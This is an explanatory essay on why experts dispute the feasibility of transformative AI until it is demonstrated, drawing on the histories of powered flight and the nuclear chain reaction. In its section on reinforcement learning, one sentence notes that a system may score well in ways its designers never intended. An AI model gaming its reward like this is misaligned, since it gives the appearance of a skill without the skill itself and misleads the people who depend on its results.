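# Why the feasibility of transformative AI is disputed before it is demonstrated, and what historical precedent suggests

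## The claim and the terms it uses

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. No AI system has yet done this, and people who work on AI disagree about whether such a system can be built, by what methods, and how soon. Vague words account for part of the disagreement. But people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models under human review. Some writers on AI expect the dispute to last until someone builds a working system, based on the history of technology, especially powered flight and the nuclear chain reaction.

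The best-known statement of this view is Eliezer Yudkowsky's October 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", announced in the *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He was writing against people who wanted to postpone safety work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, until AGI was visibly close. One of his replies was that key technologies very often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, both to the general public and to scientists outside the leading group, and often to the scientists inside it. His evidence was Wilbur Wright's pessimism about flight in 1901 and Enrico Fermi's about a uranium chain reaction in 1939.

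Yudkowsky acknowledged that people also said flight was decades away when it actually was. His point was that "I don't see how to do this" feels the same whether the achievement is fifty years away or two. He therefore predicted that disagreement about AGI would continue into the last years or months before it exists, and that no earlier sign would convince everybody.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) also likens present uncertainty about AI to that of 1933, when the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear power as "moonshine". Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is mostly about how technology changes over time, and that metaphors and rules of thumb shape it more than technical knowledge does. If they are even partly right, the historical argument is worth laying out in steps that people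 can check.

### The argument in four premises

Yudkowsky did not number his premises. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. In major past cases, informed people disputed whether the thing was feasible until someone demonstrated it.
2. Those cases are representative of major technologies.
3. The causes of the dispute were general ones, and not peculiar to aircraft or uranium.
4. The same causes operate in AI research.

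The conclusion is that we should expect informed people to dispute the feasibility of transformative AI until someone demonstrates it.

Premises 1 and 2 make a statistical argument: if dispute preceded most major technologies, it will probably precede the next one. Premises 3 and 4 give a reason for counting AI among them. The statistical argument is weakened by a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the cases we remember differ from the cases that occurred. Flight and fission are famous partly because eminent people were wrong about them, and people rarely retell the story of a machine that arrived as everyone expected. The overall argument could survive some of this distortion, because a well-understood cause needs fewer supporting examples than a pattern with no known explanation, but it would then depend mainly on premises 3 and 4.

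In Premise 1, a demonstration is a public result that leaves informed people little room to deny that somebody has done the thing. If the word meant whatever event ended the dispute, no dispute could end before a demonstration, and the premise would be true by definition. Under the definition used here, a technology whose feasibility informed people had agreed on years before anyone built it would be a counterexample. "Informed people disputed" also has to mean more than a lone dissenter, since a large enough field will always have one.

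### Two conclusions that people add

People who make this argument often also claim that expert doubt is weak evidence of impossibility and that the technology is near. Both claims are separate from the conclusion above, which would hold even for a technology that never arrives, since people would go on disputing its feasibility indefinitely.

How weak is expert doubt as evidence? Three terms from probability help here. Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before counting a new piece of evidence; Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, describes it as a starting point that further evidence can update. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To take account of the evidence,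 one multiplies:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

To use invented figures, suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a proposed machine is impossible, then learns that informed people dispute whether anyone can build it. Suppose too that informed people dispute the feasibility of every impossible machine and of eight in ten possible ones. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, so her odds that the machine is impossible go from 1:4 to 1.25:4, and her probability rises from 20% to about 24%. If informed people disputed only one in ten possible machines, the ratio would be 10 and her probability would rise to about 71%.

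If dispute precedes nearly every success, the mere fact of dispute is weak evidence of impossibility, however often the doubters are right about the failures. This applies only to the news that some experts doubt that a machine will work. Near-unanimous rejection is stronger evidence, and so is a calculation showing that the machine would have to create energy from nothing. Both should be far less common for machines that later work, so each has a larger ratio.

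Yudkowsky's thesis does not imply that the technology is near. If the thesis is right, the dispute looks much the same whether AGI is five or fifty years away, so the likelihood ratio between those hypotheses is close to 1 and the dispute barely changes their odds. The people he was answering were therefore wrong to take their own doubts as a sign that AGI was far off, and it would be equally wrong to take those doubts as a sign that it is close. Yudkowsky did not make the second mistake, and wrote that confident predictions of timing are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead. Someone who thinks transformative AI is near needs other evidence, such as trends in what AI systems can do.

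### Transformative AI and AGI

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that definition leaves much to judgment, he added three more detailed conditions, any of which would be enough. AI would qualify if it could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drove such a transition. It would also qualify if it could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, at roughly the cost of employing people. Finally, it would qualify if AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, became the main driver of such a transition.

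Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people misunderstood the definition, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to a much milder change. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment, on which the change after the industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death or either world war. However, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what it would mean for advances in AI to produce such a change.

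The term AGI has a longer history. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001. Definitions have multiplied since. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take a well-educated adult as the standard and test for ten broad mental abilities; they scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and its GPT-5 at 57%. The choice of wording can shift forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, which Sarma and colleagues summarise, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

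AGI is defined by what a system can do, and transformative AI, in Karnofsky's basic definition, by its effect on the world. An AI that was superb at a few kinds of research might transform society without being general, and a general AI might sit unused for years. Sarma and colleagues separate the existence of a capability from its deployment and from its effects on society. They note that American manufacturing saw productivity gains from electricity only two to four decades after first adopting it. Informed people could therefore accept a demonstration of AGI and still dispute whether it would be transformative.

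### Four senses of "feasible"

Calling something feasible can mean that physics allows it, that a known method can reach it, that somebody can afford it, or that somebody can achieve it by a certain date, and people dispute AI in all four senses. Those who argue that physics allows it usually cite the human brain as an existence proof, a working example that shows a thing is possible but not how to build it. Philosophers such as John Searle, whom Fisher and Severini count among the strong sceptics, reply that the brain's intelligence may depend on its biology, in which case the brain would not show that machines can be intelligent. Disputes about method concern today's techniques. Cost matters because some definitions include it. Under Karnofsky's, for example, one way for AI to qualify is to do most jobs for about what it costs to employ people. Forecasters address whether AI can be achieved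 by a certain date.

A sceptic who says "it can't be done" can be right in one sense and wrong in another. He may mean only that no known method will do it, which can be true when he says it and false three years later. We therefore need to know which sense a past sceptic had in mind before judging whether he was right. Fisher and Severini divide the AI debate differently, into whether non-biological intelligence is possible, what time frame suits predictions, and what path technological growth will take. They regard the answers as beyond scientific proof. Their division leaves out method and cost, the senses that experiments and prices bear on most directly.

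### Methods, and how researchers test them

A method dispute is a disagreement over whether a particular technique can produce a capability, rather than whether any technique can. Müller and Bostrom, in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), asked experts which research approaches might contribute most to machines that do most human jobs as well as a typical person, and let them pick several. Of the respondents, 47.9% chose cognitive science, 39.6% chose artificial neural networks, and 32.5% chose methods that nobody yet knew. Neural networks now underlie the leading systems, and the argument has shifted to whether scaling them (using more computation, more data and larger networks) will be enough. *Position* (2026), for example, argues that the gains from enlarging a single model are shrinking and that researchers should look to agentic systems, which plan and carry out tasks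 in many steps.

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function to the next layer. A training program sets the weights using a very large number of examples. It compares the network's output with the desired output, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Engineers choose the design and the data, but they do not write the rules that the finished network follows. They often learn what it can do only by training and testing it.

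A large language model is a neural network that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, and often connect it to tools such as a search engine. To produce an answer, a program runs the model, picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Good prediction seems to require some grasp of the facts and arguments in the text, and a large part of the dispute over method is about how deep that grasp is.

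In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Its developers need a way to score the outcome, but they don't have to supply the correct move at each step. DeepMind used reinforcement learning in AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, and developers now apply it to language models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The system may find ways to score well that its designers never intended, so a high reward does not guarantee the skill they wanted.

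A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. Sarma and colleagues report that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, and that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years. Test questions can also leak into training data, so a system may be tested on questions it was trained on. Burnell and colleagues therefore ask for private tests, independent checks, and scores from a representative sample of adults who did the same tasks under the same conditions. Even with better tests, people could still disagree about what a result means. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), when researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model in 2023, the two sides of the debate largely agreed on what the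 model had done but disagreed over whether it counted as general intelligence.

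## Powered flight: what "feasible" and "demonstrated" mean

By the mid-1890s several people had built machines that did part of what an aeroplane has to do. Otto Lilienthal made hundreds of glides in Germany before one killed him in 1896. In England Hiram Maxim drove a steam-powered machine weighing more than three tons along a track until it rose off the rails. Maxim recalled that when he began, people generally did not believe a large machine could lift itself. On 6 May 1896 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew a 30-pound steam-driven model about half a mile over the Potomac. Alexander Graham Bell watched the flight, and it was photographed, according to a Scientific American report reprinted in *1906 Aero Club*. But nobody had yet flown a powered machine that carried a person and could be steered and landed.

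Lord Kelvin, the most eminent physicist in Britain, expected nothing to come of powered flight. Major Baden Baden-Powell, who became honorary secretary of the Aeronautical Society of Great Britain in November 1896 according to Archives Hub, wrote to him while trying to rebuild the society. Kelvin replied that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning", as Quotewise quotes him, and that he expected no good results from any of the trials he had heard of. He gave no reasons. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* also credits him with saying in 1895 that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible, but doesn't say where. The letter is better evidence of his opinion, and in it he makes no claim about what physics allows.

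### Newcomb's argument

Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known astronomers in America, did give reasons, first in *Is the Airship Coming?* (McClure's magazine, September 1901) and again in the Independent in October 1903. He reused most of the later article in a chapter of his *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906).

Newcomb's main argument compares a flying machine with an exact copy at twice the scale. Every surface of the copy, including the wings, has 2 × 2 = 4 times the area, so at the same speed the air can hold up four times the weight. But every volume is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as large, so the copy weighs eight times as much. Each square foot of wing must therefore carry twice the load. Newcomb reckoned that a larger engine would not make up the difference, because a steam engine of twice the size would give more than four times the power but less than eight. Making the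 parts thinner would save weight but also weaken them. He concluded that the smallest possible flying machine would be the first to succeed.

He asked his readers to imagine a machine that fits in a watch-case and can fly round a room carrying a button. He did not give the machine's weight. Assuming it weighed a quarter as much as the button, his rule gives the following results, with all weights measured in buttons.

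| Length of each part, compared with the original | Weight the wings can hold up | Weight of the machine | Weight left for a load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 11.25 | 6.75 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | 31.25 | 31.25 | 0 |

This machine can never carry five buttons, however much it is enlarged, and at five times its original length it can only just lift itself. Newcomb asked whether a machine of any size could carry a person, and on these assumptions none could. He thought animals showed the same pattern, since most fliers are small insects and the largest, the condor, reportedly has trouble taking off after a large meal.

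In the terms of the previous section, he granted that human flight might be physically possible, but he denied that any known method could achieve it and doubted that it would be affordable. He allowed that someone might discover a far stronger material, an unsuspected force, or even a way to control gravity. Without such a discovery, he thought, "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" could not make a practicable machine in which people would fly long distances. In his 1906 book he called the demonstration of this as complete as that of any physical fact could be. He could also hardly imagine a Bostonian reaching New York more quickly or cheaply by air than by rail.

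### Which assumption failed

The arithmetic is correct, and designers of large aircraft still have to account for it. But it applies only to machines of the same design, as Newcomb acknowledged. Bell had pointed out that a builder could escape the rule by changing the design, in effect combining many small machines. Newcomb agreed, but asked how anyone would combine the forces of ten thousand watch-sized fliers. Bell already had a partial answer in his kites, which he assembled from small four-sided cells of spruce and silk, each weighing about a third of an ounce. He made bigger kites by adding cells of the same size, so weight and lifting surface grew at the same rate. According to *1906 Aero Club*, one kite of 1,300 cells carried over 280 pounds.

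Langley's machines broke the rule too. His man-carrying machine was four times the size of his petrol-driven model. If he had simply enlarged the model, the full-sized machine would have weighed 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much. By the same report, it weighed only 16 times as much, so its weight had grown only as fast as its wing area. Newcomb had warned that a machine enlarged this way would be weaker, and Langley's may have been, as we will see.

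The table also holds speed fixed. A wing's lift grows with the square of its speed, so the doubled machine, with eight times the weight on four times the wing area, can still fly if it goes about 1.4 times as fast. Flying animals seem to make up for their weight in this way. Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* reported that a Paris investigator, M. de Lucy, had found that heavier birds, bats and insects have less wing for their weight. Newcomb knew that speed helped. He calculated that a flat wing ten feet square would need to move at no more than a few hundred feet per second to support a man, but he then asked how the man would stop.

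The power needed to fly is drag multiplied by speed, and for wings of a given shape drag rises in proportion to weight. The doubled machine therefore needs about 8 × 1.4 ≈ 11 times the power, while Newcomb's doubled steam engine supplies less than eight times. So a larger machine of the same design needs an engine that produces more power per pound. Car makers were already building lighter petrol engines, without discovering any new force, but Newcomb treated the engines of his day as more or less fixed. He also pictured metal wings, and in 1901 he asked for a metal so light that a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick would weigh no more than a ton, and so rigid that the sheet would be as stiff as a board. The Wrights instead stretched cotton cloth over wooden frames and joined two wings, one above the other, with struts and wire, which made a stiff structure out of light parts.

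Birds showed that physics allows heavier-than-air flight, but they left open whether a machine of steel, cloth and petrol could fly at ten or twenty times the weight of a large bird. Newcomb argued that "the example of the bird does not prove that man can fly", and logically he was right. Birds show that something heavier than air can fly if it weighs no more than a large bird and has muscles and a brain. A flying machine has to carry a pilot of about 150 pounds, who is heavier than any flying bird, and use an engine instead of muscles.

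Maxim's and Langley's machines bore on that question much more directly, and here Newcomb is harder to defend. He knew that Maxim's machine had risen from its track, but he knew of no follow-up to the experiment and took that as a sign that the difficulties were insurmountable. Langley's 30-pound model had flown five years before Newcomb wrote, in 1901, that the first successful flyer would be the work of a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

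Newcomb also argued from precedent. He rejected the popular argument, which few people would now defend, that nothing is impossible because we have seen many wonders. He argued instead that when earlier generations have failed to solve a problem, their successors almost never solve it without discovering some agency that nobody had conceived of before. He compared flight with squaring the circle, which mathematicians attempted for centuries before proving it impossible. This reasonable-sounding rule misled him. The Wrights had things that earlier experimenters lacked, such as a light petrol engine and good measurements of wings, but none of them was the kind of entirely new discovery he had in mind.

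Arthur C. Clarke's *Profiles of the Future* (1962) uses Newcomb as an example of a "failure of nerve", in which a sceptic has all the relevant facts but will not accept where they lead. Clarke, a science-fiction writer, distinguished this from a "failure of imagination", in which the sceptic reasons correctly from known facts but does not allow for decisive ones still undiscovered. His label for Newcomb seems mostly right, because Newcomb allowed generously for undiscovered facts but insisted that flight needed them, when Maxim and Langley had already given him reason to think otherwise. Still, nobody in 1901 had worked out how a pilot could control such a machine, and accepting the existing evidence would not have shown Newcomb how. Clarke's labels also depend on hindsight. People mostly remember the sceptics who were wrong, but at the time a sceptic who has lost his nerve looks much like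 one who is right to reject a hopeless machine.

### What the Wrights did differently

Langley's full-sized machine, built with government money, was launched by catapult from the top of a houseboat on 7 October 1903 and dropped into the Potomac. The New York Times, in an editorial headed *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, called the attempt a ridiculous fiasco and mocked the cork jacket of the pilot, Charles Manly. Business Jet Traveler quotes a Times editorial of that year which predicted that a real flying machine would take between one million and ten million years to develop. Langley's team tried again on 8 December, but the rear wings collapsed during the launch and the machine fell into the river again. Historians still disagree over whether the catapult snagged the machine or the frame was too weak. If the frame was too weak, Newcomb's warning about thin parts deserves some credit.

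Nine days later Wilbur and Orville Wright, bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, flew at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. Their engine gave about 12 horsepower and weighed about 180 pounds, while Manly's gave about 52 and weighed about 200. They needed less power because they had better wings and propellers. Their 1901 glider had produced far less lift than the published tables predicted, so that autumn they built a wind tunnel, tested some 200 miniature wings in it, and found which shapes gave the most lift for the least drag. They designed their propellers as rotating wings, worked out how much power the machine would need, and built an engine light enough to supply it. In 1906 Scientific American's report estimated that Langley's arrangement, with one pair of wings behind the other, could lift only about 20 pounds per horsepower, while wings placed one above the other could lift 100 to 150.

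They also approached control differently. Most designers wanted a machine that would balance itself, and usually set the wings in a shallow V to achieve this. The brothers explain in *Wright Brothers Aeroplane* that this worked in calm air, but that in wind the forces meant to restore balance upset it. They decided that such a machine might interest scientists but would have no practical value, so they gave the pilot the means to balance theirs himself. He could twist the wings so that one side lifted more than the other, turn a rudder at the back, and tilt a small horizontal surface at the front to climb or descend. They practised on gliders, making hundreds of glides in 1902 before they added an engine, whereas Manly had never flown anything when Langley's catapult launched him.

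Wilbur's famous pessimism dates from the bad season of 1901, but the source for it is his own later account. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* has him confessing that in 1901 he told Orville that "man would not fly for fifty years", and Business Jet Traveler dates the confession to 1908. By then he had succeeded and was telling a story against himself, so he may have rounded or exaggerated the number. His May 1900 letter to the engineer Octave Chanute is better evidence of what he thought at the time. In it, he describes his belief that human flight is possible as a disease that keeps getting worse. If the later story is accurate, he doubted the date but had probably not given up on flight itself. The story comes from the best-placed insider, but it is only a single anecdote in support of Yudkowsky's claim that even insiders misjudge the timing.

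Wilbur did not avoid predictions after that, although he said in his confession that he had. In a letter of January 1908, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, he held to his forecast that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem independently. He also recalled that Archdeacon, Santos-Dumont and Ferber, three leading figures in Paris aviation, had said two years earlier that someone in France would surpass the Wrights within three months. On 13 January 1908 the French aviator Henri Farman flew a circle of more than a kilometre. Wilbur might have denied that this solved the problem, because Farman could not bank his machine as the Wrights could. The three forecasters in Paris had been far too optimistic, but Wilbur's estimate of five years was also starting to look too long.

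### From Kitty Hawk to Le Mans

On 17 December 1903 the Wright brothers made four flights. The longest lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet over the ground against a strong wind, with five local people watching. Many of the newspaper stories that followed were fanciful and wrong, according to East Carolina University. Scientific American reported a successful experiment nine days after the flights and called the Kitty Hawk flight successful again in June 1904, although people often say the magazine refused to believe in these flights. In January 1906 its editors doubted a later claim, that the brothers had since flown much further.

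That news came from the Wrights' letter to Captain Ferdinand Ferber of the French army, printed in a Paris motoring paper. In it they reported a series of flights near Dayton in the autumn of 1905, the longest of nearly 39 kilometres. *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance* (Van Hare, 2016) quotes the editors' reasons for doubting the report. Langley had never successfully launched his man-carrying machine. Dayton was a fairly large town, yet American reporters, who the editors said would come down the chimney if someone locked the door, had apparently missed the flights. The brothers would neither publish proof nor fly in public. The editors also asked why they would offer the invention to France before their own government.

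These were sensible questions. One would expect the press to report months of flights outside a large town, so the lack of coverage did count against the story. But the editors had overlooked their own magazine's report of a trial near Dayton in June 1904. The other points had ordinary explanations. The Wrights avoided publicity because they had no patent until May 1906 and feared that rivals would copy their controls. Van Hare reports that they had also written to the American government and that the army had not replied.

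The magazine changed its mind within three months, without anyone on its staff seeing a flight. William Hammer, a founding member of the new Aero Club of America, was puzzled by the conflicting reports, so he went to Dayton and came away convinced. The club then published an account by the brothers that named seventeen witnesses. Scientific American's *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances* (1906) reports that the editors sent all seventeen a list of questions and received eleven replies. On 7 April the editors told readers they had "no doubt whatever" that the brothers had built the first successful man-carrying flying machine.

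European doubters held out longer. A leading German aeronautical journal had called the reports an American bluff. In Paris, Ernest Archdeacon, a wealthy patron of French aviation, kept up his attacks. In January 1908, Chanute complained in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright* (1908) of the "outrageous things" Archdeacon had said at an Aero Club dinner. The Wrights did not fly between October 1905 and the spring of 1908, so the doubters had nothing new to look at. The brothers were trying to sell the machine and would not show it without a contract.

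By this time, however, few of the French doubters thought that powered flight was impossible. Alberto Santos-Dumont had flown short distances before crowds in Paris in 1906, and French builders were competing to go further. The doubters disputed whether two bicycle makers from Ohio were years ahead of the French. This dispute was about who had done what, unlike Newcomb and Kelvin's dispute with the inventors, though popular accounts tend to conflate the two.

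On the evening of 8 August 1908, Wilbur flew at a racecourse near Le Mans before a crowd that included members of the Aero Club of France and Paris journalists. French pilots kept their wings level and skidded round corners for fear of falling, but Wilbur banked steeply and turned where he liked. Léon Delagrange, a leading French pilot, said, "We are beaten." On 6 September Delagrange set a French record of just under 30 minutes, and on 21 September Wilbur stayed up for more than an hour and a half. Archdeacon publicly made amends. In November Wilbur wrote that the French seemed to be making up for their "former abuse" (*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, 1908).

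The Le Mans flights directly proved only what Wilbur could do in 1908, but they persuaded people about 1903 and 1905 because a man who could fly like that had plainly been practising for years. The brothers achieved powered flight in December 1903, but if a demonstration has to be public and leave informed people little room for denial, they did not demonstrate it until more than four and a half years later. Up to 1903, the case supports the first premise, that informed people dispute feasibility until someone demonstrates it, since Newcomb and Langley were both informed and disagreed completely. After that, the support is weaker. The Aero Club of America and Scientific American accepted the Wrights' claims on testimony in 1906, and by then short public hops in Paris had shown that a machine could leave the ground with a man on board. The premise holds best for long flights under full control,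 and even there some well-informed people were convinced two years before the public display.

### Doubting the test along with the result

The sociologist of science Harry Collins uses the term "experimenter's regress" for a circular dispute in which doubters and claimants can get stuck. He described it in *Changing Order* (1985) after interviewing physicists about gravitational waves. Joseph Weber had announced around 1969 that his detectors, which were large aluminium bars, were picking up these waves. Other physicists built detectors and mostly found nothing, which could mean that Weber was wrong or that their detectors were poor. To decide, they had to know what a good detector would record, which depends on whether waves of that strength reach the Earth. But they needed a good detector to find that out. Each side will therefore doubt any detector whose results contradict its view of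 the waves.

The argument in Scientific American in January 1906 was partly circular in this way. The editors found a flight of 38 kilometres unbelievable, largely because Langley had failed, so they distrusted the letter that reported it. Because they distrusted the letter, it could do little to change their minds. To some extent this is good reasoning, since a less likely claim needs stronger evidence. But if no available evidence would be strong enough, people can't correct a mistaken belief.

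Collins thought that some experiments avoid the regress. His example was a laser that can vaporise concrete, because everybody can see whether it works, whatever they think of the theory. An aeroplane is much more like the laser than like Weber's bars. A spectator at Le Mans needed no view on lift or engine weight to see that Wilbur was in the air and going where he wanted. The regress could last only while the evidence consisted of letters and second-hand reports, and even then the editors ended it by writing to witnesses, whose answers did not depend on whether flight seemed plausible in New York. Disputed AI results often lack a test as plain as watching an aeroplane fly.

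Even the test for powered flight was open to some dispute. At Le Mans, a falling weight pulled the Wrights' machine along a rail to launch it. Admirers of Santos-Dumont, whose aeroplane took off on its own wheels, still say that a machine launched this way had not really flown by its own power. The Wrights had used no weight at Kitty Hawk in 1903, though they did have a rail and a strong headwind. The objection affects who gets credit for flying first, but it has little force against a flight of an hour and a half, because the push from a falling weight lasts only a few seconds.

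The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (October 1908) reported that Newcomb had published another article that September and still did not share the general belief in great practical progress. By then the argument had moved from whether people could fly to whether flying would be of much use, which a display over a racecourse could not settle. Newcomb died in 1909. Two years later Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in stages, and Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* opened by quoting Newcomb's claim that no known materials, machinery or force could carry people long distances through the air.

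## The nuclear chain reaction, 1933 to 1942

Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, made his "moonshine" remark on 11 September 1933, at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester. Reports of his words differ. In the Times version, which the physics blog post *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reprints, he called one way of transforming atoms a poor and inefficient way to produce energy, and said that anyone who looked for a source of power there was talking moonshine. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a version limited to the means and knowledge then available. A footnote in Leo Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) gives a third version, from a 1939 biography, in which Rutherford thought it unlikely that anyone would ever get commercially useful energy from atoms. Only the third version extends his doubt to future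 methods.

The remark was correct about the method he had in mind, which was new. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, had fired protons (hydrogen nuclei) at lithium. When a proton hit a lithium nucleus, the nucleus split into two helium nuclei and released about 17 million electron volts, whereas a chemical reaction such as burning releases only a few per atom. But nuclei are tiny targets, and they repel protons because both carry a positive charge. Rutherford later said that only about one proton in 100 million hit a nucleus. If each proton carries a million electron volts, the machine uses 100 trillion electron volts for every 17 million released, or about six million times as much.

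Other scientists disagreed about whether atomic energy was practical. An Associated Press report of Rutherford's speech quoted the Columbia physicist Isidor Rabi and two chemists in support of him, but Ernest Lawrence, who built accelerators at Berkeley, thought releasing the energy was purely a matter of marksmanship. In 1936 Niels Bohr said that practical atomic energy seemed more remote the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau came closest to predicting what happened. He said in 1934 that charged particles looked hopeless, but that a reaction started by neutrons and releasing more of them would solve the problem.

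*Advent calendar #23* summarises the historian John Jenkin's argument that Rutherford privately took atomic energy seriously, knew that neutrons might release it, and played the prospect down to postpone a terrible weapon for as long as possible. There is some evidence that he took it seriously. Badash and colleagues report that around 1930 he told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, that experiments on nuclei might one day matter to the country's defence. In a January 1936 lecture, he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could find an efficient way to produce them. It is harder to believe that he deliberately hid his views, because he gave that lecture in public and had told a friend privately that he slept soundly, since on such an old planet any atoms that could disintegrate dangerously should have done so long ago.

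### Szilard's missing element

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin for London after the Nazis took power, read about the speech in a newspaper. He recalled thinking of a way round the problem soon afterwards, while crossing Southampton Row. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the two could produce four, the four eight, and so on. After eighty doublings there would be more than 10<sup>24</sup> neutrons, about as many as there are atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. The reaction would make its own projectiles. The lump of the element would have to be large enough, because too many neutrons would escape through the surface of a small one.

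From March 1934 Szilard filed patent applications that set out these principles, including the critical size of the lump. He assigned the chain-reaction patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He had not yet found an element that would sustain a chain reaction. His first candidate was beryllium, because according to the published masses its nucleus was heavy enough to break into two helium nuclei and a neutron. The published mass of helium turned out to be wrong, and beryllium is stable. He then considered hiring someone to test all ninety-two elements, but he thought the job sounded boring and could not interest other physicists in it. His 1934 application had named uranium and thorium among the elements with energy to release.

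In Rome that same year, Enrico Fermi's group was already bombarding uranium with neutrons and, without realising it, splitting some of the nuclei. The group thought it had probably made new elements heavier than uranium, and most of the chemists who studied the products over the next four years agreed. Every nuclear reaction then known chipped a small piece off a nucleus or, at most, broke a very light one apart. According to Badash and colleagues, no scientist was prepared to believe that a heavy atom could break into large pieces.

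Szilard's last candidate was indium, which seemed to have more radioactive forms than it should. In 1938 he spent two weeks experimenting on it in Rochester, New York, and found an explanation for the extra forms that did not involve splitting. On 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty asking it to withdraw the patent, because he could not make the process work. *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard* (Anderson, 1974) dates Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann's discovery of uranium fission in Berlin to the next day. Szilard heard of it in January from the physicist Eugene Wigner, and on 26 January he cabled London to disregard his letter.

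Szilard's case is a better example than Wilbur Wright's remark of how an insider could fail to see what was coming. Szilard had invented the idea and wanted it to work, but a dated letter records that he gave up. Giving up was reasonable, since his candidate elements had failed and he knew of no others worth testing. He needed a discovery that he could not have predicted. Newcomb had said roughly the same about flight, but he was wrong.

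### Fermi's ten per cent

The chemists Hahn and Strassmann had found barium, an element a little over half as heavy as uranium, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus must have split in two, releasing about 200 million electron volts. At Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer at first gave a colleague a supposed proof that this was impossible. A few hours later he saw the evidence on an oscilloscope, and within minutes he was suggesting that the split should also release neutrons.

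There was good reason to expect fission to release neutrons. The most common uranium nucleus has 92 protons and 146 neutrons. It can split into barium and krypton, whose heaviest stable forms have 92 protons between them but only 132 neutrons, leaving a surplus of 14. The fragments might release some of these neutrons, which could then split other nuclei. Or the surplus neutrons might turn into protons inside the fragments through beta decay, which releases electrons and would leave no free neutrons to continue the reaction. In January 1939 nobody had measured how much of each took place.

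Fermi had just moved to Columbia University in New York. On 26 January he told a conference in Washington that fission might release neutrons. Around 1 February Szilard asked Rabi to tell Fermi that fission very likely released neutrons, that these might lead to a chain reaction and to bombs, and that physicists should keep the matter secret. Rabi reported that Fermi had answered "Nuts!", and he and Szilard went to ask Fermi why. As Szilard recalled it, Fermi spoke of "the remote possibility that neutrons may be emitted in the fission of uranium", in which case a chain reaction could be made. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if people might die of it.

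Fermi's figure seems to apply to the first step, whether fission releases neutrons, from which the chain reaction would follow, though he may have meant both steps together. Either way, he gave the estimate before anyone had done the experiment. We know of it only through Szilard, who had argued the other side and recorded the story on tape some twenty years later. Badash and colleagues take "Nuts!" as a reply to the request for secrecy, which Fermi thought premature, so the word is weak evidence of how improbable he found the physics.

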